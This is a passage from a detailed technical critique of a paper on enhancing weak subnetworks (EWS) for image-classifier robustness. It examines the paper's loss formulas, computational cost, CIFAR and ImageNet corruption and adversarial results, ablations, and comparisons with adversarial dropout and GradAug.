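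The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Distillation normally puts the teacher first, which would be D_KL(M ‖ α) here, but the paper's formula puts the subnetwork first. The formula might mean D_KL(α ‖ M), or it might only follow the argument order of PyTorch, a programming library whose KL function takes the student's output first but computes the usual teacher-first divergence.

An invented network with two classes and two channels shows how these details can matter. Its margin is the sum of the channels' contributions, as in the ten-channel example. Channel 1 contributes −0.5 and channel 2 contributes 2.5, so the full network has a margin of 2 and gives the correct class a probability of 0.88. The weak subnetwork keeps only channel 1 and gives the correct class a probability of 0.38. The table shows the effect of one training step that uses only the distillation term, with λ =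 1 and a step size of 0.1. The step adjusts the two contributions directly.

| Divergence | Gradient through the full network's output | Change in channel 1 | Change in channel 2 | Full network's new margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D_KL(M ‖ α) | Blocked | +0.050 | 0 | 2.050 |
| D_KL(M ‖ α) | Allowed | +0.024 | −0.026 | 1.998 |
| D_KL(α ‖ M) | Blocked | +0.059 | 0 | 2.059 |
| D_KL(α ‖ M) | Allowed | +0.008 | −0.050 | 1.958 |

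When the gradient is blocked, only channel 1 changes. The full network's margin grows by as much as the subnetwork's, so the student improves but its margin stays 2.5 below the teacher's. When the gradient is allowed, channel 1 grows and channel 2 shrinks. This makes the contributions more even, as in network A of the ten-channel example, but doesn't increase the full network's margin.

The cross-entropy term adds about 0.024 to the full network's margin in the same step. That outweighs the small decrease in the second row but not the larger one in the fourth, where the full network ends the step less confident in the correct answer than it began. Training with the same formula could therefore strengthen the full network directly or hold it back, depending on how the programmer implements it.

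If the gradient is blocked and the full network is wrong, distillation makes both networks more confident in the wrong class. In the example, if the other class were the correct one, distillation with the first divergence would move the margin 0.05 in the wrong direction, but the cross-entropy term would move it about 0.18 in the right direction, so the net change would still be toward the correct class.

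In the main paper, Guo and colleagues do not specify which stored batch normalization statistics the subnetwork uses or updates. If each training step runs the full network and then the subnetwork, and both update the same running averages in the typical way, those averages end up about 47% from the full network and 53% from the subnetwork. In the earlier example, where a channel had a mean of 10 in the full network and 7 in the subnetwork, the stored mean would be about 8.4, which matches neither. Sharing statistics could make subnetworks look stronger at test time and the full network weaker, even if their weights were equally good. Separate statistics for the subnetwork, or recalibration after training, would avoid the problem.

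### Training on attacked images

For adversarial robustness, Guo and colleagues combine EWS with adversarial training. At each step, PGD computes an attacked image x′ against the full network.

The controller then looks for subnetworks with low accuracy on these attacked images, and both terms of the loss use them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}(M(x'),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha(x'),M(x'))$$

So a "vulnerable" subnetwork in this search is one that misclassifies images designed to fool the full network. It may not be the easiest subnetwork to attack directly.

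Attacking each subnetwork separately would test this properly, but it would take much more computation. If a forward pass takes one unit of work, a backward pass, which computes gradients, takes roughly two. Each PGD step uses one of each, so an adversarial training step with ten PGD steps and one weight update takes about 33 units. Attacking eight subnetworks every tenth training step would add an average of 24 units per training step, and attacking the subnetwork being trained would add another 30.

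Using the same attacked images for both networks should also help a subnetwork's stability carry over to the full network, because the KL term on x′ reduces their disagreement on perturbed images. Ordinary EWS compares the two networks only on its usual training images. Data augmentation such as AugMix, which Guo and colleagues describe as complementary to EWS, makes those images more varied and could also help stability carry over.

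EWS also works with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that asks the full network to classify clean images correctly and to give similar outputs on clean and attacked ones. With the distillation term written as D, the loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}=\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(M(x),y)+\mathrm{KL}(M(x'),M(x))+\lambda D$$

In the first version of the paper, γ is 1/6, so the stability term has six times the weight of the classification term. Many implementations of TRADES instead weight the classification term by 1 and the stability term by 6. Converting the loss above to that form multiplies every term by six, so a λ of 1 becomes 6. Adding EWS to such an implementation with λ left at 1 would make the distillation term one-sixth as strong, relative to the other terms, as a λ of 1 makes it in the loss above.

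In the revised version, the distillation divergence for TRADES "is also computed on clean examples". This most likely means that D has two parts, KL(α(x′), M(x′)) and KL(α(x), M(x)), although it could also mean that the clean part replaces the attacked one. With both parts, training would reduce the two networks' disagreement on clean images as well as attacked ones, but would require a second pass through the subnetwork.

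### Differences between the two versions

The two versions of the paper give different default settings:

| Setting | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Controller training | Every 10 epochs, on 10% of the training data | Every 10 steps, on the current batch |
| Width (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Distillation weight (λ) | 1, or 0.7 on ImageNet | 1 |

The change from epochs to steps makes controller training much more frequent. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch has about 391 steps with the batches of 128 that Guo and colleagues used for adversarial training. In the first version, the classifier therefore takes about 3,900 steps between rounds of controller training. Over 200 epochs, that gives 20 rounds, compared with about 7,800 controller updates in the revised version. The total amount of controller training differs less, because each round in the first version uses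 5,000 images, or about 39 batches. If each batch produces one update, the revised version has about ten times as many updates, spread much more evenly through training.

These schedules are hard to reconcile. In the revised version, Guo and colleagues report that the classifier's error rises significantly when more than 10 steps pass between controller updates. Yet the first version reports clear improvements from EWS with an interval nearly 400 times as long. The longer rounds of controller training may have made up for the infrequent updates. Or much of the benefit may come from training subnetworks of any kind, in which case an outdated controller would do little harm.

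The change in width nearly doubles the share of weights a subnetwork keeps between two layers, from about 25% to 49%. Guo and colleagues tested five widths from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that 0.5 and 0.7 usually worked best. They suspect that the outputs of very narrow subnetworks differ so much from the full network's that the distillation loss disrupts training, while those of very wide ones already match too closely for the subnetworks to learn much. *Boosting Residual Networks with Group Knowledge* (2024), which presents another way to train a residual network's subnetworks on each other's outputs, reports that larger subnetworks help more than smaller ones.

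The new default is also the width of the 1,000 random subnetworks that Guo and colleagues tested, so EWS could do well in that comparison even if its benefits don't extend to other widths. Testing the trained networks at widths of 0.5 and 0.9 would show whether the subnetworks had become stronger in general.

### What EWS costs

Guo and colleagues call the extra computation negligible. The text of their revised version estimates it at roughly 3% for adversarial training, and a figure caption gives the same 3% for the corruption experiments. Judging by the number of passes through the network, 3% seems plausible for adversarial training but much too low for ordinary training.

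An ordinary training step takes three units of work, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. EWS adds a forward and a backward pass through the subnetwork, which is another three units if the subnetwork takes as much work to run as the full network. Measuring eight subnetworks every tenth step adds an average of 0.8 units per step, for a total of 3.8 extra units. The controller's calculations are small enough to ignore.

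A subnetwork can take less computation than the full network, but only if the program skips the missing parts. Many programs multiply the missing channels by zero instead, which saves no computation. The table gives the extra computation under three assumptions, again counting an adversarial training step as 33 units.

| How the subnetwork runs | Work compared with the full network | Added to ordinary training | Added to adversarial training |
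|---|---|---|---|
| Missing channels set to zero | 100% | 127% | 12% |
| Missing channels skipped, width 0.7 | 49% | 62% | 6% |
| Half of the residual paths skipped too | 25% | 31% | 3% |

Adversarial training already takes so much computation that the subnetwork adds little, and the increase for the most efficient version matches the reported 3%. The same version adds about 31% to ordinary training. Even at a width of 0.5, with half the residual paths skipped, the subnetwork would add about 16%.

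Measured training time can differ from this count. If loading and altering images takes up much of the time, the extra passes may run while the processor would otherwise be idle. The 3% could also cover only the search for weak subnetworks, not the distillation. The search alone adds about 2% to adversarial training when the missing channels are set to zero. But it adds 27% to ordinary training, so this explanation doesn't account for the 3% in the corruption experiments.

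Updating the controller less often reduces the compute needed for the search but not for distillation. With an update at every step, the search would take eight forward passes per step, more than twice the compute of ordinary training. Updating every tenth step reduces that to 0.8 passes per step, and the first version's schedule reduces it to about 0.08 if that version measures eight subnetworks on each batch of the 10% subset. Distillation still needs a forward and backward pass through the subnetwork at every step.

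The amount of computation also matters when judging the method's results. Guo and colleagues trained networks for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 180 on ImageNet. If the implementation sets missing channels to zero, 400 epochs of EWS take about as much computation as 900 epochs of ordinary training. A baseline trained for the same number of epochs therefore gets less than half the computation. More epochs might not make that baseline more robust, but testing this would require training it with the same amount of computation as EWS.

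## Results and ablations of training on weak subnetworks

EWS lowered the full network's error in nearly every comparison that Guo and colleagues report, usually by 0.5 to 3 points. The evidence on whether weak subnetworks caused the improvement comes mostly from one small ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to measure that part's contribution.

### Corrupted CIFAR images

For these tests, Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without EWS under three kinds of data augmentation: standard (random crops and mirror images), AutoAugment (combinations of image operations selected by an automatic search), and AugMix. CIFAR-100-C applies the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C to CIFAR-100. The table gives errors without and with EWS from the revised version of the paper, and the robustness gap calculated from them.

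| Dataset and augmentation | Clean error (%) | Corrupted error (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5.32 → 4.44 | 26.46 → 24.94 | 21.14 → 20.50 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAugment | 4.05 → 3.23 | 16.19 → 14.31 | 12.14 → 11.08 |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix | 4.35 → 3.76 | 13.57 → 10.80 | 9.22 → 7.04 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 23.45 → 22.41 | 50.76 → 49.08 | 27.31 → 26.67 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAugment | 23.02 → 22.16 | 44.37 → 42.40 | 21.35 → 20.24 |
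| CIFAR-100, AugMix | 22.45 → 21.81 | 38.28 → 35.24 | 15.83 → 13.43 |

For CIFAR-100 with standard augmentation, this report gives a corrupted error of 49.08%, where the paper prints 40.08%. The printed figure is almost certainly a typo, because the paper's table and text both give an improvement of 1.68 points, which implies 49.08%.

The gap between accuracy on clean and corrupted images narrows in all six rows, so EWS does more than improve accuracy in general, but the extra effect is small with standard augmentation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy then rises by 1.52 points on corrupted images and 0.88 points on clean ones, and EWS removes only 6% of the errors on corrupted images, compared with 17% on clean images. With AugMix, it removes 20% of the errors on corrupted images and 14% on clean images, and most of the gain is specific to corrupted images.

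Dropout, the baseline that trains random subnetworks without distillation, lowered the corrupted error by only 0.13 to 0.33 points. AugMix alone lowered the corrupted error on CIFAR-10 from 26.46% to 13.57%, more than eight times the improvement from EWS with standard augmentation.

Guo and colleagues write that EWS helps more with more complex augmentation, and the CIFAR results fit this. But their AugMix baseline may be weak. Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a dense ResNet-18 with AugMix and got a corrupted error of 10.8% on CIFAR-10-C, the same as Guo and colleagues' larger ResNet-50 with both AugMix and EWS. With ordinary training, the two groups' networks had almost the same error, at 26.3% and 26.46%. The groups used different training schedules, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a better-tuned AugMix baseline might already have achieved some of the 2.77-point gain.

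The same problem affects Guo and colleagues' comparison with the sparse networks of Diffenderfer and colleagues. They compare improvements over each group's own AugMix baseline, which were 2.77 points for EWS and 1.50 for the sparse networks. But the sparse ResNet-18 made by learning rate rewinding had a lower final error, 10.2% against 10.80% for EWS.

### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

On ImageNet, EWS improves mCE by about one to two points. This table adds DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through image-processing networks with altered weights. The last column shows on how many of the 15 corruptions the results improved, stayed the same or got worse with EWS.

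| Augmentation | mCE (%) | mFR (%) | Better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.5 → 75.1 | 58.0 → 56.1 | 12 / 0 / 3 |
| AutoAugment | 72.7 → 71.7 | 51.7 → 50.4 | 11 / 2 / 2 |
| AugMix | 68.4 → 67.5 | 37.4 → 36.6 | 9 / 3 / 3 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 → 58.7 | 32.1 → 30.9 | 12 / 2 / 1 |

On ImageNet, the benefit doesn't grow with stronger augmentation, and it is smallest with AugMix, which gave the largest benefit on CIFAR. Because mCE is relative to AlexNet's error, a drop of 1.4 probably means fewer than 14 extra correct answers per 1,000 corrupted images. EWS also lowered the clean error, and the tables don't include relative mCE, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in mCE is due to robustness.

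With standard augmentation, EWS lowered the error on each of the three kinds of noise by 5 or 6 points, but on the other twelve corruptions by an average of only 0.9. The pattern was similar with AugMix (2.7 points for noise and 0.7 for the rest) but disappeared with AutoAugment. Dropout lowered the error on each kind of noise by 3 points, but losses on other corruptions such as zoom blur offset this gain, so its mCE stayed at 76.5%. By contrast, pruning harmed performance on noise more than on any other corruption in experiments by Hooker and colleagues. Perhaps a network that tolerates missing channels also tolerates noise, since both add unpredictable changes to each layer's input.

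Some corruptions got worse. With AugMix, the error on low-contrast images rose from 58% to 63% of AlexNet's, the largest rise in the table.

The DeepAugment result contains a mistake. The 15 separate figures for EWS average 57.7%, but the printed average is 58.7%, and rounding can't explain a difference of a full point. The mistake is most likely in the zoom blur figure, which falls from 76% to 62% even though EWS changes it by at most 2 points with the other three schemes. A figure of 77% would give the printed average. If the average is wrong instead, the improvement is 2.7 points rather than 1.7.

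The ImageNet-P table has a similar problem. With standard augmentation, the flip rate for changes of scale appears to rise from 48% to 72% with Dropout and 71% with EWS, while the rate for zoom blur appears to fall from 72% to 52% and 49%. The first row's values are probably listed in a different order, which wouldn't affect the averages but makes the separate figures unusable. The ten figures for EWS also average 55.4%, while the table gives 56.1%.

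### Attacked images

Guo and colleagues tested adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 bound. They added EWS to standard adversarial training and to TRADES, each with and without adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains a network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights. They used PreAct ResNet-18, which is a ResNet-18 with its layers in a slightly different order, and two Wide ResNets, WRN-28-10 and WRN-34-10, which have 28 and 34 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. The table shows the error under AutoAttack, without and with EWS.

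| Training method | PreAct ResNet-18 (%) | WRN-28-10 (%) | WRN-34-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.96 → 51.84 | 47.81 → 47.17 | 47.47 → 46.58 |
| Standard with AWP | 51.43 → 50.48 | 46.41 → 45.58 | 45.96 → 45.29 |
| TRADES | 50.84 → 49.67 | 47.40 → 46.72 | 46.89 → 46.06 |
| TRADES with AWP | 49.62 → 48.58 | 44.86 → 44.22 | 43.90 → 43.17 |
| TRADES with AWP and 500,000 extra images | 48.37 → 47.23 | 41.97 → 41.23 | 40.74 → 40.05 |

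EWS lowers the error in all 15 comparisons, by 0.64 to 1.17 points. The average reduction is 0.85 points, or 85 of the 10,000 test images, and it is larger for the small network (1.08) than for the two wide ones (0.71 and 0.76). Under PGD with 20 steps, a weaker attack than the one used in these comparisons, the average reduction is 1.0 point. Most of the improvement therefore remains under the stronger attack, so it is unlikely that EWS merely hides the gradients that PGD needs.

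Other changes have larger effects. Replacing the PreAct ResNet-18 with a WRN-28-10 lowers the error of standard adversarial training by 5.15 points. For WRN-34-10, the extra images lower the error of TRADES with AWP by 3.16 points.

AWP alone also beats EWS alone in all six direct comparisons, for example 43.90% against 46.06% for WRN-34-10 with TRADES. Guo and colleagues conclude from the combined results that applying AWP to weak subnetworks is more beneficial than applying it to the whole network. But the combination adds EWS to AWP, and no row directly compares these two ways of applying AWP.

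EWS seems to contribute something that AWP does not. Its benefit averages 0.89 points without AWP and 0.81 with it, leaving out the runs with extra images. Masks are a kind of weight change, so EWS might work simply by making the minimum flatter, as AWP does, but then its benefit should shrink more when AWP is already in use.

With standard adversarial training, AWP raised the clean error of the PreAct ResNet-18 from 17.54% to 19.59%. EWS lowered the clean error in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception is WRN-34-10 with standard training and AWP, where it rose from 14.17% to 14.21%, so the paper's statement that both errors fall in all settings is slightly wrong. The text also gives the improvement in clean error for the PreAct ResNet-18 as 1.19 points, but that is the improvement under PGD. The table gives 0.69 points for clean error.

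In 12 of the 15 comparisons, the error under attack fell by more than the clean error. This counts against the idea that the networks only became more accurate in general.

### Robust networks since 2022

These results are from 2022, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a good deal since. The best EWS network has a robust accuracy of 59.95%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain the *RobustBench* leaderboard, where the first entry for the 8/255 bound is a WRN-94-16 with 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that network as first.

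Bunzel gives a higher robust accuracy of 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 network, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. This is probably the same network as the second entry on the leaderboard, which has the same clean accuracy but a robust accuracy of 73.10%. Croce and colleagues list the best known estimate of each network's robustness, which can be lower than the published figure because it can come from a stronger attack than AutoAttack.

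Much of the progress comes from bigger networks, so it is fairer to compare results within each architecture. The first two columns of numbers in this table are for TRADES with AWP and the 500,000 extra images.

| Architecture | Robust accuracy without EWS (%) | With EWS (%) | Best in the collection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 51.63 | 52.77 | 58.50 |
| WRN-28-10 | 58.03 | 58.77 | 67.73 |
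| WRN-34-10 | 59.26 | 59.95 | 62.83 |

The leading networks differ from the EWS ones in more than their training loss. For example, the best PreAct ResNet-18 was trained on artificially generated images. Even so, EWS adds about 0.7 points to a WRN-28-10, while the best later method is 9 points ahead of EWS.

The collection can also be used to check the baselines of Guo and colleagues. For WRN-34-10, it lists a robust accuracy of 53.08% for TRADES and 56.17% for the published AWP network. Their baselines reach 53.11% and 56.10%, so these two are sound. With extra data, however, the published AWP network, a WRN-28-10, reaches 60.04%, which is 2.0 points higher than their baseline and 1.3 points higher than that baseline with EWS added. At least in that row, differences in how the two groups trained a similar network affected robust accuracy more than EWS did.

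No EWS network is in the collection, so outside evaluators have not confirmed its robustness there.

Rankings on ImageNet-C have become less informative because large training sets now contain similar corruptions, as Li and colleagues pointed out. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues found that their evaluation code had been resizing and cropping images that were already the right size. Correcting this changed the order of the top two networks on their ImageNet leaderboard. They also added a set of 12 corruptions that are more realistic, partly to find out whether existing networks had become too specialised to ImageNet-C. The EWS results still allow a comparison between two ResNet-50s trained on the same images, but an mCE of 58.7% doesn't show what current models can do.

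Croce and colleagues also give an example of why the two kinds of robustness need separate tests. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. On average over all corruptions, though, adversarial training helps. Guo and colleagues' main tables report corrupted error only for networks without adversarial training, so they don't show whether the versions of EWS that withstand attacks better are also more robust to fog or noise.

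### Random subnetworks against weak ones

Guo and colleagues tested whether it matters that the subnetworks are weak by comparing three ways of choosing them, using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with standard augmentation. The first draws subnetworks at random. The second keeps the channels and paths with the lowest L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of their weights, on the assumption that small weights contribute little. The third uses the trained controller. All three use the same distillation.

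| Subnetworks trained | Clean error (%) | Corrupted error (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.32 | 26.46 | 21.14 |
| Random | 4.49 | 25.81 | 21.32 |
| Lowest norm | 4.37 | 25.45 | 21.08 |
| Found by the controller | 4.12 | 24.94 | 20.82 |

Training on the weak subnetworks found by search gains 1.52 points on corrupted images. Training on random subnetworks gains 0.65 points, or 43% of that, so the search adds 0.87 points. Training on the subnetworks with the lowest norm gains 1.01 points, about two-thirds of the full gain, and needs no controller.

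The benefit of the search is clearer in the gap between clean and corrupted error. Training on random subnetworks lowered this network's clean error by 0.83 points and its corrupted error by less, so the gap widened slightly. The network became more accurate but, by this measure, not more robust. Only the controller's subnetworks narrowed the gap noticeably, and by just 0.32 points.

EWS has a clean error of 4.12% in the ablation table but 4.44% in the main results table of the same version, for what should be the same network. This inconsistency is unresolved. If 4.44% is correct, the controller's advantage over random subnetworks on clean images shrinks from 0.37 points to 0.05, and the lowest-norm method becomes the best of the three on those images. But the gap for EWS would narrow by 0.64 points instead of 0.32.

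Guo and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the subnetworks each method chose. They assume that the lowest-norm subnetworks are weaker than random ones and that the controller's are the weakest. The order of the results fits that assumption, but three methods would fall into that order by chance one time in six.

In the supplement to the first version, Guo and colleagues write that enhancing random subnetworks has little effect on ImageNet, although distilling into them gained 0.65 points on CIFAR-10-C. The ImageNet tables in the main paper contain no run that distills into random subnetworks. The closest comparison there is Dropout, which left the mCE unchanged. But Dropout is a poor substitute for the missing run, because it gained only 0.29 points on CIFAR-10-C, less than half as much as distillation into random subnetworks. It therefore remains unknown whether, on ImageNet, searching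 for weak subnetworks is better than choosing them at random.

Other researchers have had mixed results with especially weak subnetworks. In *Supplementary Material of GradAug*, Yang, Zhu and Chen found that giving special treatment to the smallest subnetwork, which is presumably also one of the least accurate, made no big difference. Larger subnetworks had an advantage in *Boosting Residual Networks with Group Knowledge*, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the weakest ones are the most useful. Neither result tests that idea directly, because a small subnetwork is weak for a different reason than a subnetwork that is weak for its width.

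Distillation seems to matter about as much as the search for weak subnetworks. When Guo and colleagues trained the weak subnetworks on the true labels with cross-entropy, the corrupted error on CIFAR-10-C was 25.81%, compared with 24.94% for distillation. Distilling into random subnetworks also gave 25.81%, which may or may not be a coincidence. If both figures are correct, dropping either the search or distillation loses 0.87 points of the 1.52-point improvement.

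### The effect of the settings

Guo and colleagues also varied the distillation weight λ, the width ρ and the interval K between controller updates. As they raised λ through 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, the error fell steadily up to 1 and rose a little at 10, where it was still lower than without distillation. This pattern held for standard augmentation, AutoAugment and AugMix. Intermediate widths usually did best.

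All three experiments measured clean error on CIFAR-10. They show that distillation into subnetworks makes a network more accurate over a wide range of settings, but they don't show which settings make it more robust. Those could differ from the settings that make it more accurate, since random subnetworks lower the clean error without narrowing the gap.

The significant rise in error when K exceeds 10 steps is hard to reconcile with the ablation. An outdated controller should at worst choose subnetworks that are no weaker than random ones, and random ones gave a clean error of 4.49%. If the error of EWS is 4.44%, a rise of more than 0.05 percentage points would make it worse than random selection. An outdated controller might do that badly if it kept selecting the same few subnetworks, but that would mean variety matters as well as weakness.

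The default settings for λ, ρ and K also appear to have been chosen by test error, because the plots for them show the error on the CIFAR-10 test images. Choosing settings this way favours EWS a little, since ordinary training has none of them to adjust. Using separate validation images would have avoided the problem. The tuned settings also did well on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so this advantage is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

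### Single runs and two sets of figures

The result tables show no repeat runs or margins of error, so chance variation has to be estimated from other work. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the 8/255 bound had a robust accuracy of 23.78 ± 0.08% under AutoAttack after ten-step PGD training. Two faster training methods had spreads of 0.10 and 0.25 points. EWS improved accuracy under attack by 0.64 to 1.17 points, which is at least two and a half times the largest of these spreads.

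All 15 comparisons also favour EWS. If EWS had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 33,000 times. They aren't fully independent, since they share code, settings and test images, but chance is still a poor explanation. A systematic advantage, such as more careful tuning of EWS, is more plausible.

Gains on corrupted images are harder to distinguish from variation between random seeds. In *Suppress and Diversify*, eight runs of one method with different seeds differed by up to 3.4 points of accuracy on corrupted images. Those runs used a smaller network in a different setting, and EWS improved the corrupted error in all ten comparisons on CIFAR and ImageNet, so the overall benefit is probably real. The ablation result could more easily be due to chance, because each method was run once and the key difference between random and weak subnetworks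 is 0.87 points.

The two versions of the paper also disagree in a way that is hard to explain. They give these errors for EWS on CIFAR-10:

| Augmentation | Clean, first version (%) | Clean, revised version (%) | Corrupted, both versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.12 | 4.44 | 24.94 |
| AutoAugment | 3.13 | 3.23 | 14.31 |
| AugMix | 3.56 | 3.76 | 10.80 |

The clean errors should have changed only if Guo and colleagues retrained the networks with the revised version's width and controller schedule, but then the corrupted errors should have changed too. CIFAR-10-C has 750,000 images, so 0.01 percentage points is 75 images, and three retrained networks would be unlikely to match the old ones that closely. Guo and colleagues may have corrected the clean figures and overlooked the ablation table, in which case the corrupted errors may belong to the old settings.

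None of these slips reverses a result. But the ablation depends on differences of less than a point, and no independent group seems to have repeated the comparison between random and weak subnetworks. The ablation needs to be rerun with several random seeds for each method before anyone relies on it.

### Cause or by-product

The causal reading of "predicts" requires an intervention, and EWS is one. It strengthens subnetworks, and the full network becomes more robust. The ablation also supports this reading, because the random and weak subnetworks received the same kind of training for the same number of steps. Extra computation therefore can't explain the 0.87-point difference between them, although it could explain some of the 0.65 points that random subnetworks gain over ordinary training.

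Extra computation is also unlikely to explain the adversarial results. EWS adds only about 3% to 12% to the computation of adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues found that stopping adversarial training early improved robustness, so spending the extra computation on more epochs would probably not help the baseline. But Guo and colleagues ran the ablation only with ordinary training, so the main paper gives no evidence that training weak subnetworks improves adversarial robustness more than training random ones.

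Even on corrupted images, the ablation changes both which subnetworks are used and how strongly distillation affects the weights. A weaker subnetwork usually disagrees more with the full network, so its KL divergence is larger and the distillation term has more influence. Suppose the average divergence is 0.2 for random subnetworks and 0.6 for the controller's. With λ set to 1 in both cases, the distillation term is three times as large for the controller's subnetworks. Random subnetworks might work as well with λ set to 3. The results for λ show that the strength of distillation affects the clean error, so a fair test would find the best λ for each way of choosing subnetworks.

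Such a test could also show whether a simpler method would be enough. Touvron (2023), in *Co-training 2L Submodels for Visual Recognition*, draws two submodels for each image by dropping layers at random and trains each on the label and on the other's output. If random subnetworks with a well-chosen λ did as well as weak ones, the controller would be unnecessary.

Even if the advantage of training on weak subnetworks held up, it would not show that strengthening them is what makes the full network robust. The full network does not use its subnetworks' outputs when it classifies an image. For example, storing separate batch normalization means and variances for each subnetwork could make the subnetworks much more accurate without changing the full network's output on any image. Any benefit to the full network therefore has to come through the weights it shares with its subnetworks.

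A more defensible causal claim is that weight changes that help weak subnetworks also tend to help the full network. In the ten-channel example, evening out the channels' contributions helps the full network only if larger contributions are also more sensitive to noise. Researchers could check this in real networks by measuring the size and noise sensitivity of each channel's contribution before and after EWS.

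They could also train several networks with each method of choosing subnetworks (random, lowest-norm and controller-chosen), recalibrate batch normalization, and measure the accuracy of the same subnetworks in each network on noisy images. If improving subnetworks helps make the full network robust, the networks whose subnetworks improved most should also be the most robust as a whole, even among those trained with the same method. If a network trained on random subnetworks ended up with equally strong subnetworks but was less robust as a whole, subnetwork strength would not explain the difference.

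## Comparative experiments: other ways to train or distill subnetworks

In EWS, the controller picks weak subnetworks, the full network teaches them, and both receive the same images. Other methods train different subnetworks, use a different teacher or change the images, and some make networks more robust without training subnetworks separately. Comparing these methods with EWS helps show how much of its benefit depends on finding weak subnetworks.

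### Choosing a harmful mask for each image

Adversarial dropout, an older method, looks for a harmful mask for each training image, whereas the EWS controller never sees an image. Park, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*, start from a random dropout mask and change some of its entries to push the network's output as far as possible from a target:

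$$m_{\mathrm{adv}}=\arg\max_{m} D\left(t,\,f(x;m)\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{H}\lVert m_s-m\rVert\le\delta$$

Here m_s is the random mask, H is the number of hidden units it covers, D is a divergence and δ limits how far the mask may change. The target t is either the true label or the output of the network with the random mask.

One gradient gives a good approximation. For a hidden unit with output hᵢ, the product of hᵢ and the derivative of D with respect to hᵢ estimates how much the unit adds to the divergence. Suppose these products are −0.9, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 for four units, and the random mask keeps the first two. The most harmful change is to switch off unit 1, which was bringing the output closer to the target, and this raises the divergence by about 0.9. The next most harmful is to switch on unit 4, which adds about 0.1. Without the limit δ, the search could remove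 every unit in the layer and leave nothing to train. A similar problem could arise with the EWS controller if it always keeps only the skip connections.

Park and colleagues repeated each experiment eight times on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ordinary dropout had an average error of 0.53%. Training the network to give similar outputs under two random masks lowered the error to 0.50%. Replacing one of those masks with a harmful one lowered it to 0.46% or 0.47%, depending on the divergence, or three or four fewer errors per 10,000 digits. With labels for only 1,000 training digits, these two methods were practically tied.

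Harmful masks worked better than random ones, which is consistent with the EWS ablation. But Park and colleagues measured only clean error, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so their results don't show whether harmful masks make a network more robust.

They suggest that these masks help by removing the most useful units, which gives units that had learned little a chance to contribute. In a small network trained to reconstruct digits, adversarial dropout did leave fewer filters unused than ordinary dropout. Using more of the filters would make contributions more even, but in the ten-channel example, more even contributions helped the full network only when large contributions were also more sensitive to noise.

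### Random subnetworks and resized images

*GradAug* (Yang, Zhu and Chen, 2020) chooses subnetworks at random and changes the images to make their task harder. In each training step on ImageNet, the full network learns from the original images and their labels. Three subnetworks then receive copies randomly resized to between 128 and 224 pixels a side and learn to match the full network's output for the originals.

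Each subnetwork has at least 90% of the channels in each layer, and so at least 81% of the weights between two layers. Each subnetwork keeps the first channels in the layer, so wider subnetworks contain all the narrower ones. These subnetworks are probably much more accurate than those in EWS.

The main EWS paper does not say whether subnetworks should update the stored batch normalization statistics, but GradAug does. When the subnetworks updated them, training accuracy was good but test accuracy was very low, so Yang, Zhu and Chen let only the full network update them. The resized images probably caused part of the mismatch, but this result suggests that anyone reproducing EWS should keep the statistics separate.

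They tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. For comparison, they used Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another.

| Training method | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 0.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7 | 75.5 | 27.90 |
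| GradAug | 21.2 | 73.2 | 36.51 |
| Mixup | 22.1 | 70.5 | 30.76 |
| Mixup and GradAug | 21.9 | 68.5 | not given |
| CutMix | 21.4 | 74.6 | 37.73 |
| CutMix and GradAug | 20.4 | 73.0 | 40.26 |

GradAug lowers the mCE by 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for EWS with standard augmentation, but it also lowers the clean error by 2.5 points. *Suppress and Diversify* reports a plain corrupted error of 60.8% for a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 76.7%, so one point of mCE corresponds to about 0.8 points of error. At that rate, GradAug lowers the corrupted error by only about 1.8 points, so the robustness gap widens. In the EWS ablation, random subnetworks also improved clean accuracy more than corrupted accuracy.

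Adding GradAug to Mixup, by contrast, lowers the clean error by only 0.2 points and the corrupted error by about 1.6, so the gap between them narrows. Training random subnetworks can therefore accompany a real gain in robustness, at least with some kinds of augmentation.

The types of corruption that improve also vary. GradAug alone leaves the average error on noise unchanged and helps most on pixelated images, where the error falls from 72% to 64% of AlexNet's. Training on shrunken images may explain the gain on pixelated images, because both lack fine detail. But when Yang, Zhu and Chen add GradAug to Mixup, the error falls by 6 to 9 points on each kind of noise and rises from 65% to 77% on pixelated images. EWS with standard augmentation also helped most on noise, but GradAug's differing results make it doubtful that subnetwork training has a characteristic effect on noise.

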